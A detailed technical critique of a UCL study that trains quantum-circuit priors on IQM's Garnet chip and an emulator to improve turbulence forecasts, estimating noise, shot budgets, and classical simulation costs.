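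The file for the Garnet result is named "Q-Prior_iqm_0-9_32768.npy". The "0-9" fits ten qubits numbered from 0 to 9, but 32,768 is the number of possible bit strings for fifteen qubits. The team may have spread the ten-qubit result over finer bins, or the number may mean something else. File names are weak evidence, but the code that constructs the target in "QPRIOR_tcf_final.py" should settle the question.

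Zhou, Zhu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in a later paper from another group, *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (2026), by defining the statistic they want before assigning the strings. One of their circuits has eight qubits, and each of its 256 strings stands for one cell in a 16 × 16 table of how often two quantities take particular values together. They also allow a target that divides the flow's energy among eddies of different sizes, and note that normalising it discards the total energy.

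It is also unclear how many distributions the UCL team trained. In Wang and colleagues' training procedure, the target samples come from the whole collection of snapshots, which would produce one Q-Prior describing the long run. But their storage calculation counts 595 trained circuits for the channel flow, one per snapshot. A circuit trained on a single snapshot learns the speeds at that moment. These may resemble the long-run distribution, since one frame of turbulence contains many eddies, but they are not an invariant measure. The calculation for Garnet also seems to assume many circuits, because it gives 2 megabytes for the full set, while the 240 angles of one circuit take up about 2 kilobytes.

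## How the hardware run was carried out

Wang and colleagues trained the channel-flow circuit, which has roughly 240 angles, on Garnet's qubits 1 to 10. They ran 50 epochs with 20,000 shots per iteration and report a quantum runtime of under 11 hours.

IQM's compiler translated the circuit into operations that the chip can perform. Garnet has only two kinds of native gate, the controlled-Z gate and a single-qubit pulse that *Designing a Machine Learning-Driven, Cross-Hardware Emulator for Noisy Quantum Computers* (2025) gives as

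$$\mathrm{PRx}(\theta,\phi) = R_z(\phi)\,R_x(\theta)\,R_z(-\phi).$$

One such pulse followed by an $R_z$ rotation can replace any series of rotations on one qubit. The $R_z$ rotation needs no pulse of its own, because the control electronics only shift the phase of later pulses. Each qubit's three rotations per layer can therefore be reduced to one pulse, so eight layers on ten qubits need 80 pulses instead of 240.

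This also means that many of the 240 angles are redundant. The leftover $R_z$ rotation passes through a controlled-Z gate unchanged and merges with the next layer's rotations, so each qubit loses one independent angle between each pair of adjacent layers. It loses two more, one at the start of the circuit and one at the end, where an $R_z$ rotation has no effect on the results. That leaves at most 150 independent angles.

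### Why the team dropped Sirius

The team first tried Sirius, a 16-qubit IQM chip, but the training did not converge well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chip's limited fidelity, its restricted connections between qubits, and the sensitivity of finely divided histograms to noise. Fidelity measures how closely a gate's result matches the ideal one, so a fidelity of 99% means roughly one error in a hundred uses.

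| Median value | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Single-qubit gate fidelity | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Controlled-Z gate fidelity | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Time for a 1 to decay to 0 ($T_1$) | 29.3 µs | 39.0 µs |
| Time a superposition keeps its phase ($T_2$, Ramsey) | 23.3 µs | 7.8 µs |

Garnet and Sirius are equally accurate on single-qubit gates, but controlled-Z gates fail about 2.4 times as often on Sirius. Sirius preserves a superposition's phase three times as long, but this helps little in such a short circuit. A controlled-Z gate on Garnet typically takes 20 to 40 nanoseconds, according to *Technology and Performance Benchmarks of IQM's 20-Qubit Quantum Computer* (Abdurakhimov, Adam and colleagues, 2024). A chain of ten qubits needs two rounds of these gates per layer, because a qubit can't take part in two gates at once. Eight layers of these gates therefore take 0.3 to 0.6 microseconds.

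The layout of Sirius also suits the circuit poorly. Its qubits connect through a central resonator, so linking two of them requires moving one qubit's state into the resonator and back. This lets distant qubits interact, but the UCL circuit only links neighbours. Garnet's qubits sit on a square grid with a direct, switchable connection between neighbours.

The team's published comparison shows better distributions from Garnet. But Wang and colleagues describe moving to Garnet and using fewer histogram bins as a single step, so some of the improvement may come from the coarser histogram. Wang told IQM that Garnet "definitely has better fidelity", and the figures for the controlled-Z gate support that.

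### Garnet in IQM's own benchmarks

Abdurakhimov and colleagues, describing the chip for IQM, report a median controlled-Z fidelity of 99.5%, a median single-qubit error of 0.09%, and a $T_1$ of around 40 microseconds. The UCL figures are nearly the same, except that the controlled-Z error rate is 0.71% rather than 0.5%.

A difference of this size could come from calibration, which changes over time. *Quantum-assisted tracer dispersion in turbulent shear flow* (2025), in which another group used Garnet to reconstruct fluid statistics, plots the chip's error rates separately for two days. Wang and colleagues give one set of medians without a date.

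In IQM's benchmark, Abdurakhimov and colleagues ran several controlled-Z gates at once but kept them well apart. When they ran the gates closer together, the mean fidelity fell by 0.6 percentage points. The UCL circuit's gates run side by side along a chain, so their fidelity is probably lower than the benchmark's headline figure.

The benchmark also includes the readout error, which is missing from the UCL table. The median error is 3% per qubit when the chip reads all the qubits together.

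### A rough estimate of the noise

With the UCL team's median fidelity and the 72 controlled-Z gates of a ten-qubit chain, the share of shots in which none of these gates goes wrong is about

$$0.9929^{72} \approx 0.60.$$

This figure is an estimate that assumes errors are independent and every gate has a typical error rate. The same calculation for Sirius gives 0.28, before counting the errors from moving states in and out of the resonator.

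This share depends heavily on the fidelity. Using IQM's figure of 99.5% would raise it to 0.70, while lowering the UCL figure by 0.6 percentage points to allow for gates running close together would reduce it to 0.39. The compiler could also change the number of gates. Removing the one round of controlled-Z gates that has no effect on the results would leave 63 gates and raise the share to 0.64. But if the compiler could not arrange the ten qubits as a chain, it would have to swap qubits, and each swap would add three controlled-Z gates.

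Single-qubit pulses and readouts also add errors. All 80 pulses succeed in about 92% of shots, and all ten readouts are correct in about 74%. Multiplying the three shares gives about 40% of shots with no error at all.

Some faulty shots are still useful. A phase error just before measurement doesn't change the result. If the strings stand for speed bins, a wrong final bit moves a sample by one bin, while a wrong first bit moves it by 512. In the worst case, the faulty shots scatter evenly over all the strings. If a quarter of the bins should be almost empty, those bins would then receive about 15% of all the shots.

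Training on the chip can compensate for some of this. The optimisation program works from the noisy histogram, so it can choose angles that would give too sharp a peak on a perfect machine, and the noise then flattens the peak to about the right height. But training can't stop the noise from adding counts to bins that should be empty.

### How the team reduced the effect of noise

The team cut the histogram from 1,024 bins to 256. With 20,000 shots, this raised the average count per bin from about 20 samples to about 78 and lowered the typical random fluctuation in a bin from 23% to 11%. If the team did this by merging bins in groups of four, errors in the last two bits no longer mattered, since those bits only distinguish bins within a group.

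The price is a less detailed Q-Prior. A histogram with 256 bins has 255 independent probabilities, hardly more than the circuit's 240 angles.

Wang and colleagues also write that "higher-resolution distributions exhibit increased robustness" against noise in the circuit, and that coarse ones tend to collapse. This seems to conflict with their decision to use fewer bins because fine histograms were sensitive to noise. They may mean different kinds of resolution, such as the number of qubits and the number of bins, but they don't explain this.

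To correct readout errors, the team used M3, short for matrix-free measurement mitigation. The principle is easiest to see with one qubit. Suppose the readout is wrong 3% of the time for either value, and the qubit should give 1 in 80% of shots. The chip will report 1 in

$$0.80 \times 0.97 + 0.20 \times 0.03 = 78.2\%$$

of them. Anyone who knows the error rate can work backwards from 78.2% to 80%. For ten qubits, a full table of how often each string turns into each other string has about a million entries. M3 estimates the error rates from calibration runs and corrects the histogram without having to build and invert the whole table.

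Abdurakhimov and colleagues also used M3 when testing how many of Garnet's qubits they could entangle in a single state. They could confirm entanglement among 14 qubits without the correction and among all 20 with it. Readout correction can make a large difference on this chip, but it doesn't correct gate errors, which by the estimate above still affect about 45% of the UCL team's shots.

The team also averaged histograms over repeated trials, which reduces random fluctuations but not systematic distortion. It discarded batches in which too many shots returned all zeros or all ones. Wang and colleagues attribute these batches to brief losses of coherence or drift in the controls.

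Discarding such batches is reasonable if a temporary fault caused them, but it can also bias the result. All zeros and all ones are valid strings, and if the strings are speed bins, these two represent the ends of the range. Wang and colleagues don't give the threshold or the number of batches they discarded, so readers can't tell how much this selection affected the Q-Prior.

### Tests with other settings

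Cutting the shots from 20,000 to 8,000 changed the final model's performance by less than 5%. This is plausible because the average bin in a 256-bin histogram would still hold about 31 samples. The small change suggests that random sampling noise was not the main limit on the result. All the published figures use 20,000 shots, the most that Garnet accepted per circuit.

The team varied the size of the circuit on IQM's chips from 4 to 15 qubits and from 2 to 12 layers. Larger circuits gave worse distributions. For the rise in circuit error, Wang and colleagues refer to IQM's website, and they give no separate results for each size. The same assumptions as before, with 3% readout error, show how quickly the noise should grow:

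| Circuit | Controlled-Z gates | Shots with no controlled-Z error | Also with no readout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 qubits, 2 layers | 6 | 96% | 85% |
| 10 qubits, 8 layers | 72 | 60% | 44% |
| 15 qubits, 6 layers | 84 | 55% | 35% |
| 15 qubits, 12 layers | 168 | 30% | 19% |

These estimates leave out the single-qubit pulses and any readout correction. They fit the team's choice of ten qubits for the published run. Wang and colleagues add that about 120 angles, half the number they used on Garnet, were enough to approximate the distributions reliably, although deeper circuits were better at capturing several peaks or rare extremes.

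Two of the optimisation programs, COBYLA and Adam (which follows a running average of the loss's slopes), converged poorly and produced noisy distributions. L-BFGS, which uses changes in the slopes to estimate how the loss curves, did much better. But the published comparison mentions M3 readout correction only for L-BFGS, so the correction could account for part of the improvement.

Repeating the training with five different random seeds changed the final loss by less than 5%, so the procedure was repeatable. However, a chip with a steady bias could give the same wrong distribution every time.

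### How many shots the run needed

The number of shots depends on how the optimisation program found the slopes. If it ran one circuit per epoch, the total is

$$50 \times 20{,}000 = 1\text{ million shots}.$$

If the run measured every slope on the chip by shifting each angle up and down, it needed 480 circuits per epoch and 480 million shots in all. A less accurate method needs fewer circuits because it shifts each angle only once and compares the result with the unshifted circuit.

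| Source of the slopes | Circuits per epoch | Total shots | Shots per second to finish in 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured on the chip | 1 | 1 million | 25 |
| One shift per angle | 241 | 241 million | 6,100 |
| Two shifts per angle | 480 | 480 million | 12,100 |

The chip's speed can be estimated from IQM's benchmark, in which Abdurakhimov and colleagues measured 2,600 circuit layer operations per second. They ran 1,000 circuits with 100 shots each and counted five layers per circuit, so the test must have taken about 190 seconds, or about 520 shots per second including the pauses between circuits. At this rate, a million shots would take about half an hour and 480 million almost 11 days.

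The UCL run would have been faster because it took 20,000 shots between pauses instead of 100. But every shot has to start with all the qubits at 0. If the chip waits for them to decay, it needs five times $T_1$, or about 0.2 milliseconds, to leave less than 1% of the 1s. This limits it to about 5,000 shots per second, so 480 million shots would still take 27 hours. The larger budget fits into 11 hours only if the chip reset its qubits more quickly.

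The runtime is therefore evidence against 480 million shots, but it isn't clear evidence for 1 million either. At 520 to 5,000 shots per second, 11 hours is enough for roughly 20 million to 200 million shots. However, "under 11 hours" is only an upper limit, and Wang and colleagues don't specify what it covers. It may include repeated trials, discarded batches, calibration or waiting for the classical computer.

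Their description of the training suggests the smaller budget, since they write that each update uses one batch of samples, with 20,000 shots. The README file in the team's repository doesn't confirm this. Wang and colleagues' example command for the channel flow sets the number of qubits and epochs, but not the number of shots or the method for finding slopes. The cloud service's limits don't rule out the larger budget, since Garnet accepted up to 500 circuits in one job and a full set of slopes needed 480.

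If each epoch used one circuit, the run would have produced only 50 values of the loss, too few to work out how to adjust 240 angles that start at random. COBYLA, for example, normally begins by changing each angle in turn, which already takes 241 circuits. Training with 50 circuits on the chip could have worked only if the angles were nearly right at the start or the gradients were obtained elsewhere.

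An emulator could have provided both. Wang and colleagues mention "simulator-based gradients" and give pre-training as an example of when they were available. They don't state that they used this method for the channel flow, but if they did, an ordinary computer did much of the training and Garnet adjusted a circuit that already worked. That would reconcile the small number of epochs with the short runtime.

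### What the paper leaves unclear

Pre-training could also explain why the reported number of epochs varies. Wang and colleagues give 50 for the Q-Prior in two places, but elsewhere write that training took 400 to 500 epochs "across all simulations and experiments". The README's example for the channel flow uses 500. The longer runs may have been on the emulator and the 50 epochs on the chip. If the chip did run for 500 epochs, both shot budgets would be ten times as large, and the version with two shifts per angle would need 4.8 billion shots.

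The main text and the table of resources both give 10 qubits for Garnet, but in the supplement Wang and colleagues write that they selected 10 to 15 and tested layouts with both numbers. Most likely, they tried 15 on the chip and used 10 for the published result. They chose the qubits for their coherence and low gate errors, though the ten best are unlikely to be exactly those numbered 1 to 10.

Some other figures can't be right for the ten-qubit run. Wang and colleagues report 8,000 to 20,000 "distinct outcomes" per batch, but ten qubits have only 1,024 possible strings. They may have meant the total number of samples. They also report a circuit depth (the number of successive rounds of gates) of less than 20, but eight layers, each with one round of pulses and two of controlled-Z gates, have a depth of 24. A six-layer circuit would fit the reported depth but would have 180 angles instead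 of 240.

The largest uncertainty is whether the team used the chip to train all 595 circuits counted in its storage calculation. Wang and colleagues describe these as 15-qubit circuits, which suggests they ran on the emulator, although they also list a full set for Garnet. Training them all on the chip at 11 hours each would have taken about nine months. If the 11 hours covered the whole set, Garnet would have had to complete a shot every 67 microseconds, even with only one circuit per epoch. The team therefore probably trained only one or a few circuits on the chip and calculated the storage for the rest. The README likewise lists a single Q-Prior file from IQM's hardware.

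## Whether a classical computer would need weeks

A classical computer can calculate the ideal output of the ten-qubit circuit in a fraction of a second. The figure of "weeks" comes from UCL's press release, in which Coveney says a full simulation "might take weeks". He was contrasting full simulations with AI models, not estimating how long a classical computer would need for the quantum chip's part of the work.

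A similar phrase in the paper is just as easy to misread. In a table of resources, Wang and colleagues list runtimes of "days to weeks" for other quantum algorithms, near their own figure of under 11 hours. One of these algorithms searches for the lowest energy of a molecule, using 10 to 50 qubits and 100,000 to 10 million shots per evaluation. Another embeds a quantum calculation of some of a molecule's electrons in a larger classical model. The table contains no classical runtimes, and the researchers warn in the caption against reading it as a ranking, since the algorithms do different jobs.

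### Emulating the circuit

In double precision, an emulator needs 16 bytes for each amplitude, so $N$ qubits need $2^{N+4}$ bytes. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to plan much larger emulations. Ten qubits need 16 kilobytes and 15 need about half a megabyte. Garnet's 20 qubits would need 17 megabytes, which fits easily in a phone's memory.

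The emulator then works through the gates one by one. To rotate a qubit, it sorts the amplitudes into pairs whose strings differ only in that qubit's bit, and multiplies each pair by a 2 × 2 matrix. For a controlled-Z gate it only has to reverse the sign of a quarter of the amplitudes. Counting every gate as an update of every amplitude therefore overstates the work slightly. With the roughly 312 gates estimated for the Garnet circuit, and 300 gates for a 15-qubit one, the totals are

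$$312 \times 2^{10} \approx 320{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 300 \times 2^{15} \approx 10 \text{ million updates}.$$

Montanez-Barrera and Michielsen (2026), in *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking*, provide a speed for the Nvidia A100, the type of graphics processor the UCL team used. Their emulator took about 620 seconds to run a 30-qubit circuit with 100 layers. By their formulas that circuit has 46,530 gates, so the A100 managed

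$$\frac{46{,}530 \times 2^{30}}{620\ \text{s}} \approx 8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{updates per second}.$$

At this speed, 10 million updates take about a tenth of a millisecond. A small circuit would run less efficiently, because the processor would spend most of its time starting each gate. Even if this overhead stretched every circuit to 10 milliseconds, the emulator would still be much faster than the chip. It calculates all 1,024 probabilities in one pass, while the chip has to estimate them from 20,000 shots, which takes four seconds even at 5,000 shots per second.

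Under the same assumption, the whole training run would take about four minutes. Each epoch needs two shifted circuits per angle and one unshifted circuit, which comes to 24,050 circuits over 50 epochs. A 15-qubit circuit with 270 angles, trained for 500 epochs, would take about 45 minutes. An emulator can also train faster than this, because it doesn't need to shift the angles one at a time. The software has access to every amplitude, so it can work backwards through the circuit and compute all the slopes in the time of a few runs.

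A classical computer would need weeks if it trained all 595 circuits in the team's storage calculation one after another. At 45 minutes each, they would take 19 days. Working backwards through each circuit would reduce this to a few hours, and several processors could share the job.

The team's own work is better evidence than any of these estimates. Wang and colleagues trained a 15-qubit circuit on the classical emulator. That circuit has 32 times as many possible strings as the one on Garnet, so the classical computer handled the larger version of the task.

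A classical computer could imitate the chip's noise too. A complete description of ten noisy qubits is a table of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, which takes up 17 megabytes, the same as a description of 20 noise-free qubits. The hard part would be measuring Garnet's errors accurately enough to model them.

Anyone who wants only a histogram of speeds does not need the circuit. The 595 snapshots of the channel flow have 192 × 192 points each, which gives about 22 million values in total for one velocity component. An ordinary laptop can sort these into 1,024 bins in about a second.

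### Simulating the channel flow

The training data took far more computing than the circuit did. Wang and colleagues produced the data with the lattice Boltzmann method, which represents the fluid as groups of particles on a regular grid. At each grid point, 19 numbers describe how much fluid is at rest or moving in each of 18 directions. In every time step, the moving groups travel to neighbouring points and then collide, which pushes the 19 numbers towards a local balance. Their sum gives the density at that point, and their sum weighted by direction gives the momentum.

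The simulation is a large-eddy simulation, which leaves the smallest eddies unresolved and accounts for them by adding viscosity where the flow is strongly sheared. The friction Reynolds number, $Re_\tau$, is 180, which is low for a turbulent flow. It compares half the channel's height with the thickness of the layer at the wall where viscosity dominates. Wang and colleagues checked the average speeds and the fluctuations against published data from a simulation that resolves all the eddies, and found good agreement.

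Each run began with the fluid at rest and a block in the channel to stir it up. Once the fluid had had time to cross the channel 50 times, the team removed the block and let the flow develop for the same length of time. It then recorded data for 100 "turnover times". The team did three of these runs but did not report how long they took.

The number of time steps is also unclear. Wang and colleagues mention 800, but this can't be the whole run. The particles move at most one grid point per step along the channel, so nothing could cross its 1,024 points even once in 800 steps.

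A rough estimate is still possible. The method is accurate only when the fluid moves much more slowly than sound, which travels 0.58 grid points per step. A typical flow speed is 0.1 grid points per step, so one crossing takes about 10,000 steps and 100 crossings take about 1 million.

A common definition of the turnover time is half the channel's height divided by the friction velocity, a measure of the drag at the wall. The team's ordinary Reynolds number of 3,250 is 18 times the friction Reynolds number, which makes the friction velocity 18 times smaller than the flow speed, or about 0.0055 grid points per step. Half the height is 96 points, so a turnover takes about 17,000 steps and 100 of them take 1.7 million. The grid has 37.7 million points, and the total work is

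$$2.7\ \text{million steps} \times 37.7\ \text{million points} \approx 10^{14}\ \text{point updates}.$$

How fast a processor gets through these updates depends mainly on its memory. Each update reads and writes 19 numbers of 8 bytes, or 304 bytes in total. An A100 can move about 2 terabytes per second, enough for at most 6.6 billion updates. A reasonably efficient program might reach half of that, so one run would take

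$$\frac{10^{14}}{3.3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{per second}} \approx 30{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or eight to nine hours. All three runs would keep a single A100 busy for about a day.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Halving the assumed flow speed would double the time, and storing the numbers in single precision would roughly halve it. The choice of hardware matters more. A desktop computer's main processor moves perhaps 60 gigabytes of data per second, about 33 times less than an A100, and would need around 12 days per run. Coveney's "weeks" would therefore be fair on an ordinary desktop, even for this modest flow, but the UCL team had access to data-centre graphics processors.

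QIML needs this simulation as training data, so a single forecast takes longer than the simulation alone. Reusing the trained network can save time because, judging by its size, it should produce a 1,000-step rollout in seconds or minutes.

Even then, the network produces much less data than the simulation. It predicts one value at each of 4,096 points in a cross-section, while the simulation calculates three components of velocity at 37.7 million points throughout the channel. An engineer who needs only realistic turbulence at an inlet can do without most of that data, but someone studying the flow inside the channel needs it.

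Wang and colleagues make the comparison harder to follow by writing in the paper's abstract that their forecasts "outperform leading PDE solvers". A PDE, or partial differential equation, is the kind of equation that governs a fluid. In their tests, they compared QIML with neural networks. They scored every forecast against reference data from the actual equation solver, so QIML could not have outperformed that solver on accuracy.

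### Why some simulations do take weeks

The computation needed to simulate turbulence rises steeply with the Reynolds number, because faster or larger flows contain smaller eddies relative to their overall size. If the smallest eddies are half as large, the grid needs twice as many points in each of three directions, or eight times as many in all. The time steps also have to be half as long so that the fluid doesn't skip over grid points, which brings the total increase in work to 16-fold.

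For eddies far from any wall, a standard estimate by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov puts the ratio of the largest to the smallest at $Re^{3/4}$. The number of grid points then grows as the cube of this ratio and the number of steps in proportion to it:

$$\left(Re^{3/4}\right)^3 \times Re^{3/4} = Re^{3}.$$

Doubling the speed of a flow makes it about eight times as expensive to simulate. Near a wall, the smallest structures shrink in direct proportion to $1/Re_\tau$, so on a uniform grid the cost grows as $Re_\tau^4$. Scaling up the estimate of about nine hours for the UCL team's channel gives:

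| Friction Reynolds number | Grid points | Work compared with the UCL run | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 38 million | 1 | 9 hours on one A100 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 billion | 950 | 4 days on 100 A100s |
| 5,000 | 810 billion | 600,000 | 3 weeks on 10,000 A100s |

These times assume that the processors share the work perfectly, which they never do. On the other hand, a uniform grid uses more points than necessary. Many programs space points closely only near the walls, and some replace the layer next to the wall with a simple formula. Both methods can greatly reduce the amount of computation, but the formula may be wrong for flows that separate from the wall or go around complicated shapes.

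Simulating blood flow takes a lot of computing for other reasons. Its Reynolds numbers are modest, but the vessels branch into narrower and narrower ones, and a useful simulation may have to cover several heartbeats. The figure Xue gave IQM, up to 24 hours on the fastest supercomputer, sounds shorter than "weeks" but is a huge amount of computing. For example, JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has 23,536 "superchips", each combining a main processor with a graphics processor, according to De Raedt and colleagues. A calculation that filled the machine for a day would use about 565,000 superchip-hours. A research group with 5% of the machine would need 20 days, even if the program ran just as efficiently on the smaller share.

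So Coveney's statement is reasonable for the simulations that QIML is ultimately meant to speed up, but the channel flow in the paper is much smaller.

### Where exact emulation stops

Emulating a quantum circuit becomes infeasible at some size because each additional qubit doubles the memory required. NVIDIA says a typical laptop's memory can handle about 32 qubits. That would take 69 gigabytes in double precision, more than most laptops have, or half that in single precision. *Qu-Trefoil* (2026) lists an emulation of 42 qubits on 2,048 nodes of LRZ's SuperMUC-NG.

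| Qubits | Memory in double precision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 kB | The UCL circuit on Garnet |
| 15 | 0.5 MB | The UCL team's largest emulated circuit |
| 20 | 17 MB | All of Garnet |
| 32 | 69 GB | One JUPITER superchip |
| 42 | 70 TB | A large part of SuperMUC-NG |
| 50 | 18,000 TB | More than JUPITER has |

De Raedt and colleagues simulated 50 qubits in November 2025, using 16,384 of JUPITER's superchips. They fit the amplitudes in memory by compressing each one to 2 bytes instead of 16. Memory was a bigger obstacle than time because thousands of processors can update different amplitudes at once. The superchips still have to exchange data whenever a gate links amplitudes stored on different ones. In the 50-qubit test, almost 39,000 tebibytes (about 43,000 terabytes) crossed the network in roughly 100 seconds.

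Montanez-Barrera and Michielsen found that the compression performed badly on their circuit, which tackles an optimisation problem, so they used 8 bytes per amplitude and stopped at 48 qubits. That run had 3,384 two-qubit gates and took about 41 minutes. They were testing Helios, a 98-qubit quantum computer built by Quantinuum. Above 48 qubits they had no exact result to compare it with, so they could only check whether its answers were better than random guesses, which they were up to 93 qubits.

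The limit for simulating arbitrary circuits is still about 50 qubits, despite a more recent record of 104 qubits that Nvidia announced in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer*). Storing every amplitude of 104 qubits would take about $3 \times 10^{32}$ bytes, some $10^{16}$ times JUPITER's memory, so the program must have exploited some special structure. *NVIDIA and Jülich Model Errors in a 104-Qubit Quantum Protocol* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the task as a particular protocol that prepares the special input states an error-corrected quantum computer needs for certain operations.

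The Garnet circuit uses ten qubits, 40 fewer than the largest circuit De Raedt and colleagues emulated, so it has about a trillion times fewer amplitudes. A quantum computer can save weeks on its own calculation only if that calculation is hard to emulate. Starr (2026) reports a claim of this type in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, with an estimate that a supercomputer would need about a century for the same task the quantum chip performed.

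De Raedt and colleagues point out that tensor-network methods can handle far more qubits when a circuit is shallow and creates little entanglement. These methods store a chain of smaller tables, one per qubit, instead of one long list of amplitudes. The tables grow with the entanglement between neighbouring parts of the chain.

The UCL circuit suits this approach well if its qubits form a simple chain. Only one controlled-Z gate per layer then crosses any given cut through the chain. Each such gate can at most double the number of rows and columns in the tables, so eight layers give at most $2^8 = 256$ of each. Every qubit then needs two 256 × 256 tables of numbers, which take up about 2 megabytes. A chain of 100 qubits with the same eight layers would fit into about 210 megabytes, and a laptop could draw samples from it.

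This shortcut quickly stops working as layers are added. With 20 layers, the same limit rises to about a million rows and columns, too many to store. Wang and colleagues describe roughly 50 qubits and fewer than 20 layers as a practical next step for QIML, which would bring the circuit close to the limit of exact emulation for the first time.

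## What the quantum-trained statistics changed in the forecasts

Adding the Q-Prior improved the forecasts for all three test systems. The gains were modest for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow, where the team used only the emulator. The improvement was clearest for the channel flow, where the forecast without a Q-Prior almost stopped moving. But a Q-Prior from the emulator restored the motion about as well as one from Garnet, and the team didn't try the simplest alternative, using the histogram of the simulation data itself.

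### How the forecasting network uses the Q-Prior

For the two-dimensional flows, the encoder reduces a frame of 4,096 values to 512 numbers in three stages, and the decoder reverses these stages after the matrix $K$ has moved the numbers one step forward. Wang and colleagues trained this network for 500 epochs on each system, once with the Q-Prior and once without. The loss adds up the prediction error, the term that restrains $K$ and two comparisons between the predicted distribution $\hat q$ and the Q-Prior $p_\theta$. For the channel flow, the team added a third comparison:

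$$\lambda_{\mathrm{peak}}\,\|\mathrm{TopK}(\hat q)-\mathrm{TopK}(p_\theta)\|^2 .$$

Training on the squared prediction error alone favours slightly smoothed frames. Fluid keeps entering the channel's cross-section from outside, so one frame can have several plausible successors. If a speed is equally likely to rise or fall by 1, the guess with the smallest average squared error is no change. In a rollout, the smoothing compounds. If each step preserved 99% of the strength of the fluctuations, 37% would remain after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

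The term with $K$ counters this by keeping the length of the list of 512 numbers nearly constant. *Explainable quantum-compressed machine learning for complex fluid flows* (2026) describes a related model that preserves the length exactly by running the step as a quantum circuit. In the UCL model, even a $K$ that preserved the length exactly would not be enough, because every rollout step also passes through the decoder and the encoder, and both can weaken the fluctuations.

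The Kullback–Leibler term, one of the comparisons with the Q-Prior, penalizes surplus extremes much more than missing ones. If the Q-Prior has four speed bins, with 1% of the fluid in each outer bin and 49% in each middle bin, a prediction with 10% in each outer bin has a divergence of 0.30, while one with nothing in the outer bins has a divergence of only 0.02. This small penalty for losing the extremes may be why the team found that the term on its own led to a bland average flow.

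The maximum mean discrepancy is symmetric, so it penalizes a shortage in a bin as much as an equal surplus, but both penalties are small when few values fall in that bin. The peak term penalizes the difference between the fullest bins of each histogram. This keeps the main peak from becoming too high or too low, but does not constrain the extremes.

Training also requires a slope for each penalty. An ordinary histogram doesn't provide one, because nudging a predicted speed usually leaves it in the same bin and the count doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues solve this in their version by letting a value count partly towards each of the nearest bins, in proportion to how close it is to their centres. Wang and colleagues say their loss is "fully differentiable" but don't explain how they achieved this.

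The published training procedure applies the penalties to a single frame that the network predicts from a true one. The network never trains on the statistics of its own long forecasts, even though the method is supposed to improve them. Wang and colleagues appear to have changed this in their follow-up, which applies the penalty to speeds from a rollout.

### Results with the emulator

Wang and colleagues give percentages for only two of the three systems. Both figures are reductions in mean squared error compared with the same network trained without a Q-Prior.

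| System | Error of the predicted fields, first 100 steps | Error of the energy spectrum | Where the Q-Prior came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 17.25% ± 5.25% lower | 29.36% ± 9.01% lower | Emulator |
| Kolmogorov flow | 6.57% ± 3.68% lower | 14.16% lower | Emulator |
| Turbulent channel flow | No figure | No figure | Emulator and Garnet |

The 17.25% is described in the abstract as an improvement in "predictive distribution accuracy", but in the results it is a reduction in the error of the predicted fields, a point-by-point score. The difference matters because the method is meant to reproduce the system's statistics rather than its path.

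As a point-by-point gain, it is small. A 17% reduction in the mean squared error is a 9% reduction in the typical error. If errors grow at the system's chaotic rate, starting with a 9% smaller error delays the loss of accuracy by

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.1725)\approx 0.09$$

Lyapunov times. For Kolmogorov flow the same calculation gives 0.034 Lyapunov times, or about 17 steps if a Lyapunov time lasts 500 steps.

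On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the network without a Q-Prior produced the right kind of stripes, but they drifted to one side during the rollout. It also predicted extreme values (beyond 4 in either direction) too often. With the Q-Prior, the error in these extremes fell by a factor of nearly 100. The Kullback–Leibler term is well suited to reducing this error because it penalizes surplus extremes most.

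The energy spectrum describes how a flow's energy is split between large and small structures. Without a Q-Prior, the network put too much energy into the large ones, and the Q-Prior largely corrected this.

On Kolmogorov flow, both versions predicted too wide a range of speeds and too low a central peak, but the version with the Q-Prior came somewhat closer to the data. It reduced the error by 10.39% ± 4.23% for speeds below 2. Wang and colleagues don't say what the ± ranges mean. If they are standard errors, the overall error reduction of 6.57% is only 1.8 standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence of an improvement. If they describe the spread among test forecasts, the average reduction could be much more certain.

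The length of the Kolmogorov test is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues describe rollouts of 1,000 steps, but each trajectory in their data has only 320 snapshots. Those are enough to compare long-run statistics, but too few to check a 1,000-step forecast frame by frame. Zhou and colleagues, who used the data provided with the UCL paper, stopped at 318 steps.

### The channel forecast without a Q-Prior

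For the channel flow, Wang and colleagues compare four sets of maps and curves: the simulation, the network alone, the network with a Q-Prior from the emulator, and the network with a Q-Prior from Garnet. The clearest difference is in the turbulent kinetic energy, which measures how strongly the speed at each point fluctuates around its average. The forecast from the network alone had become nearly static, so it had almost no turbulent kinetic energy.

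The forecast's map of average speeds contained fine-grained noise that the simulation's map did not. In a real turbulent flow, small irregularities move around and cancel out in a long average. If the forecast froze on one pattern, that pattern's irregularities would remain in the average, which would explain the noise.

Both Q-Priors restored the fluctuations, which were strongest near the edges of the domain, as in the simulation. They also brought the energy of small eddies closer to the correct level. This large change in behaviour matters because a forecast without fluctuations is useless for feeding turbulence into another simulation.

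In one of the team's tests, all the models, including the network alone, reproduced the standard curve of average speed against distance from the wall. This test can't distinguish a working forecast from a frozen flow with roughly correct average speeds.

### Emulator against chip

The emulator and Garnet each did better on one of the team's two direct comparisons. In the distribution of predicted speeds, the forecast trained with the emulator's Q-Prior matched the data almost perfectly. The forecast trained with Garnet's Q-Prior had a lower, slightly shifted peak, but it was still much closer to the data than the forecast without a Q-Prior. The lower peak is consistent with the flattening effect of the chip's noise.

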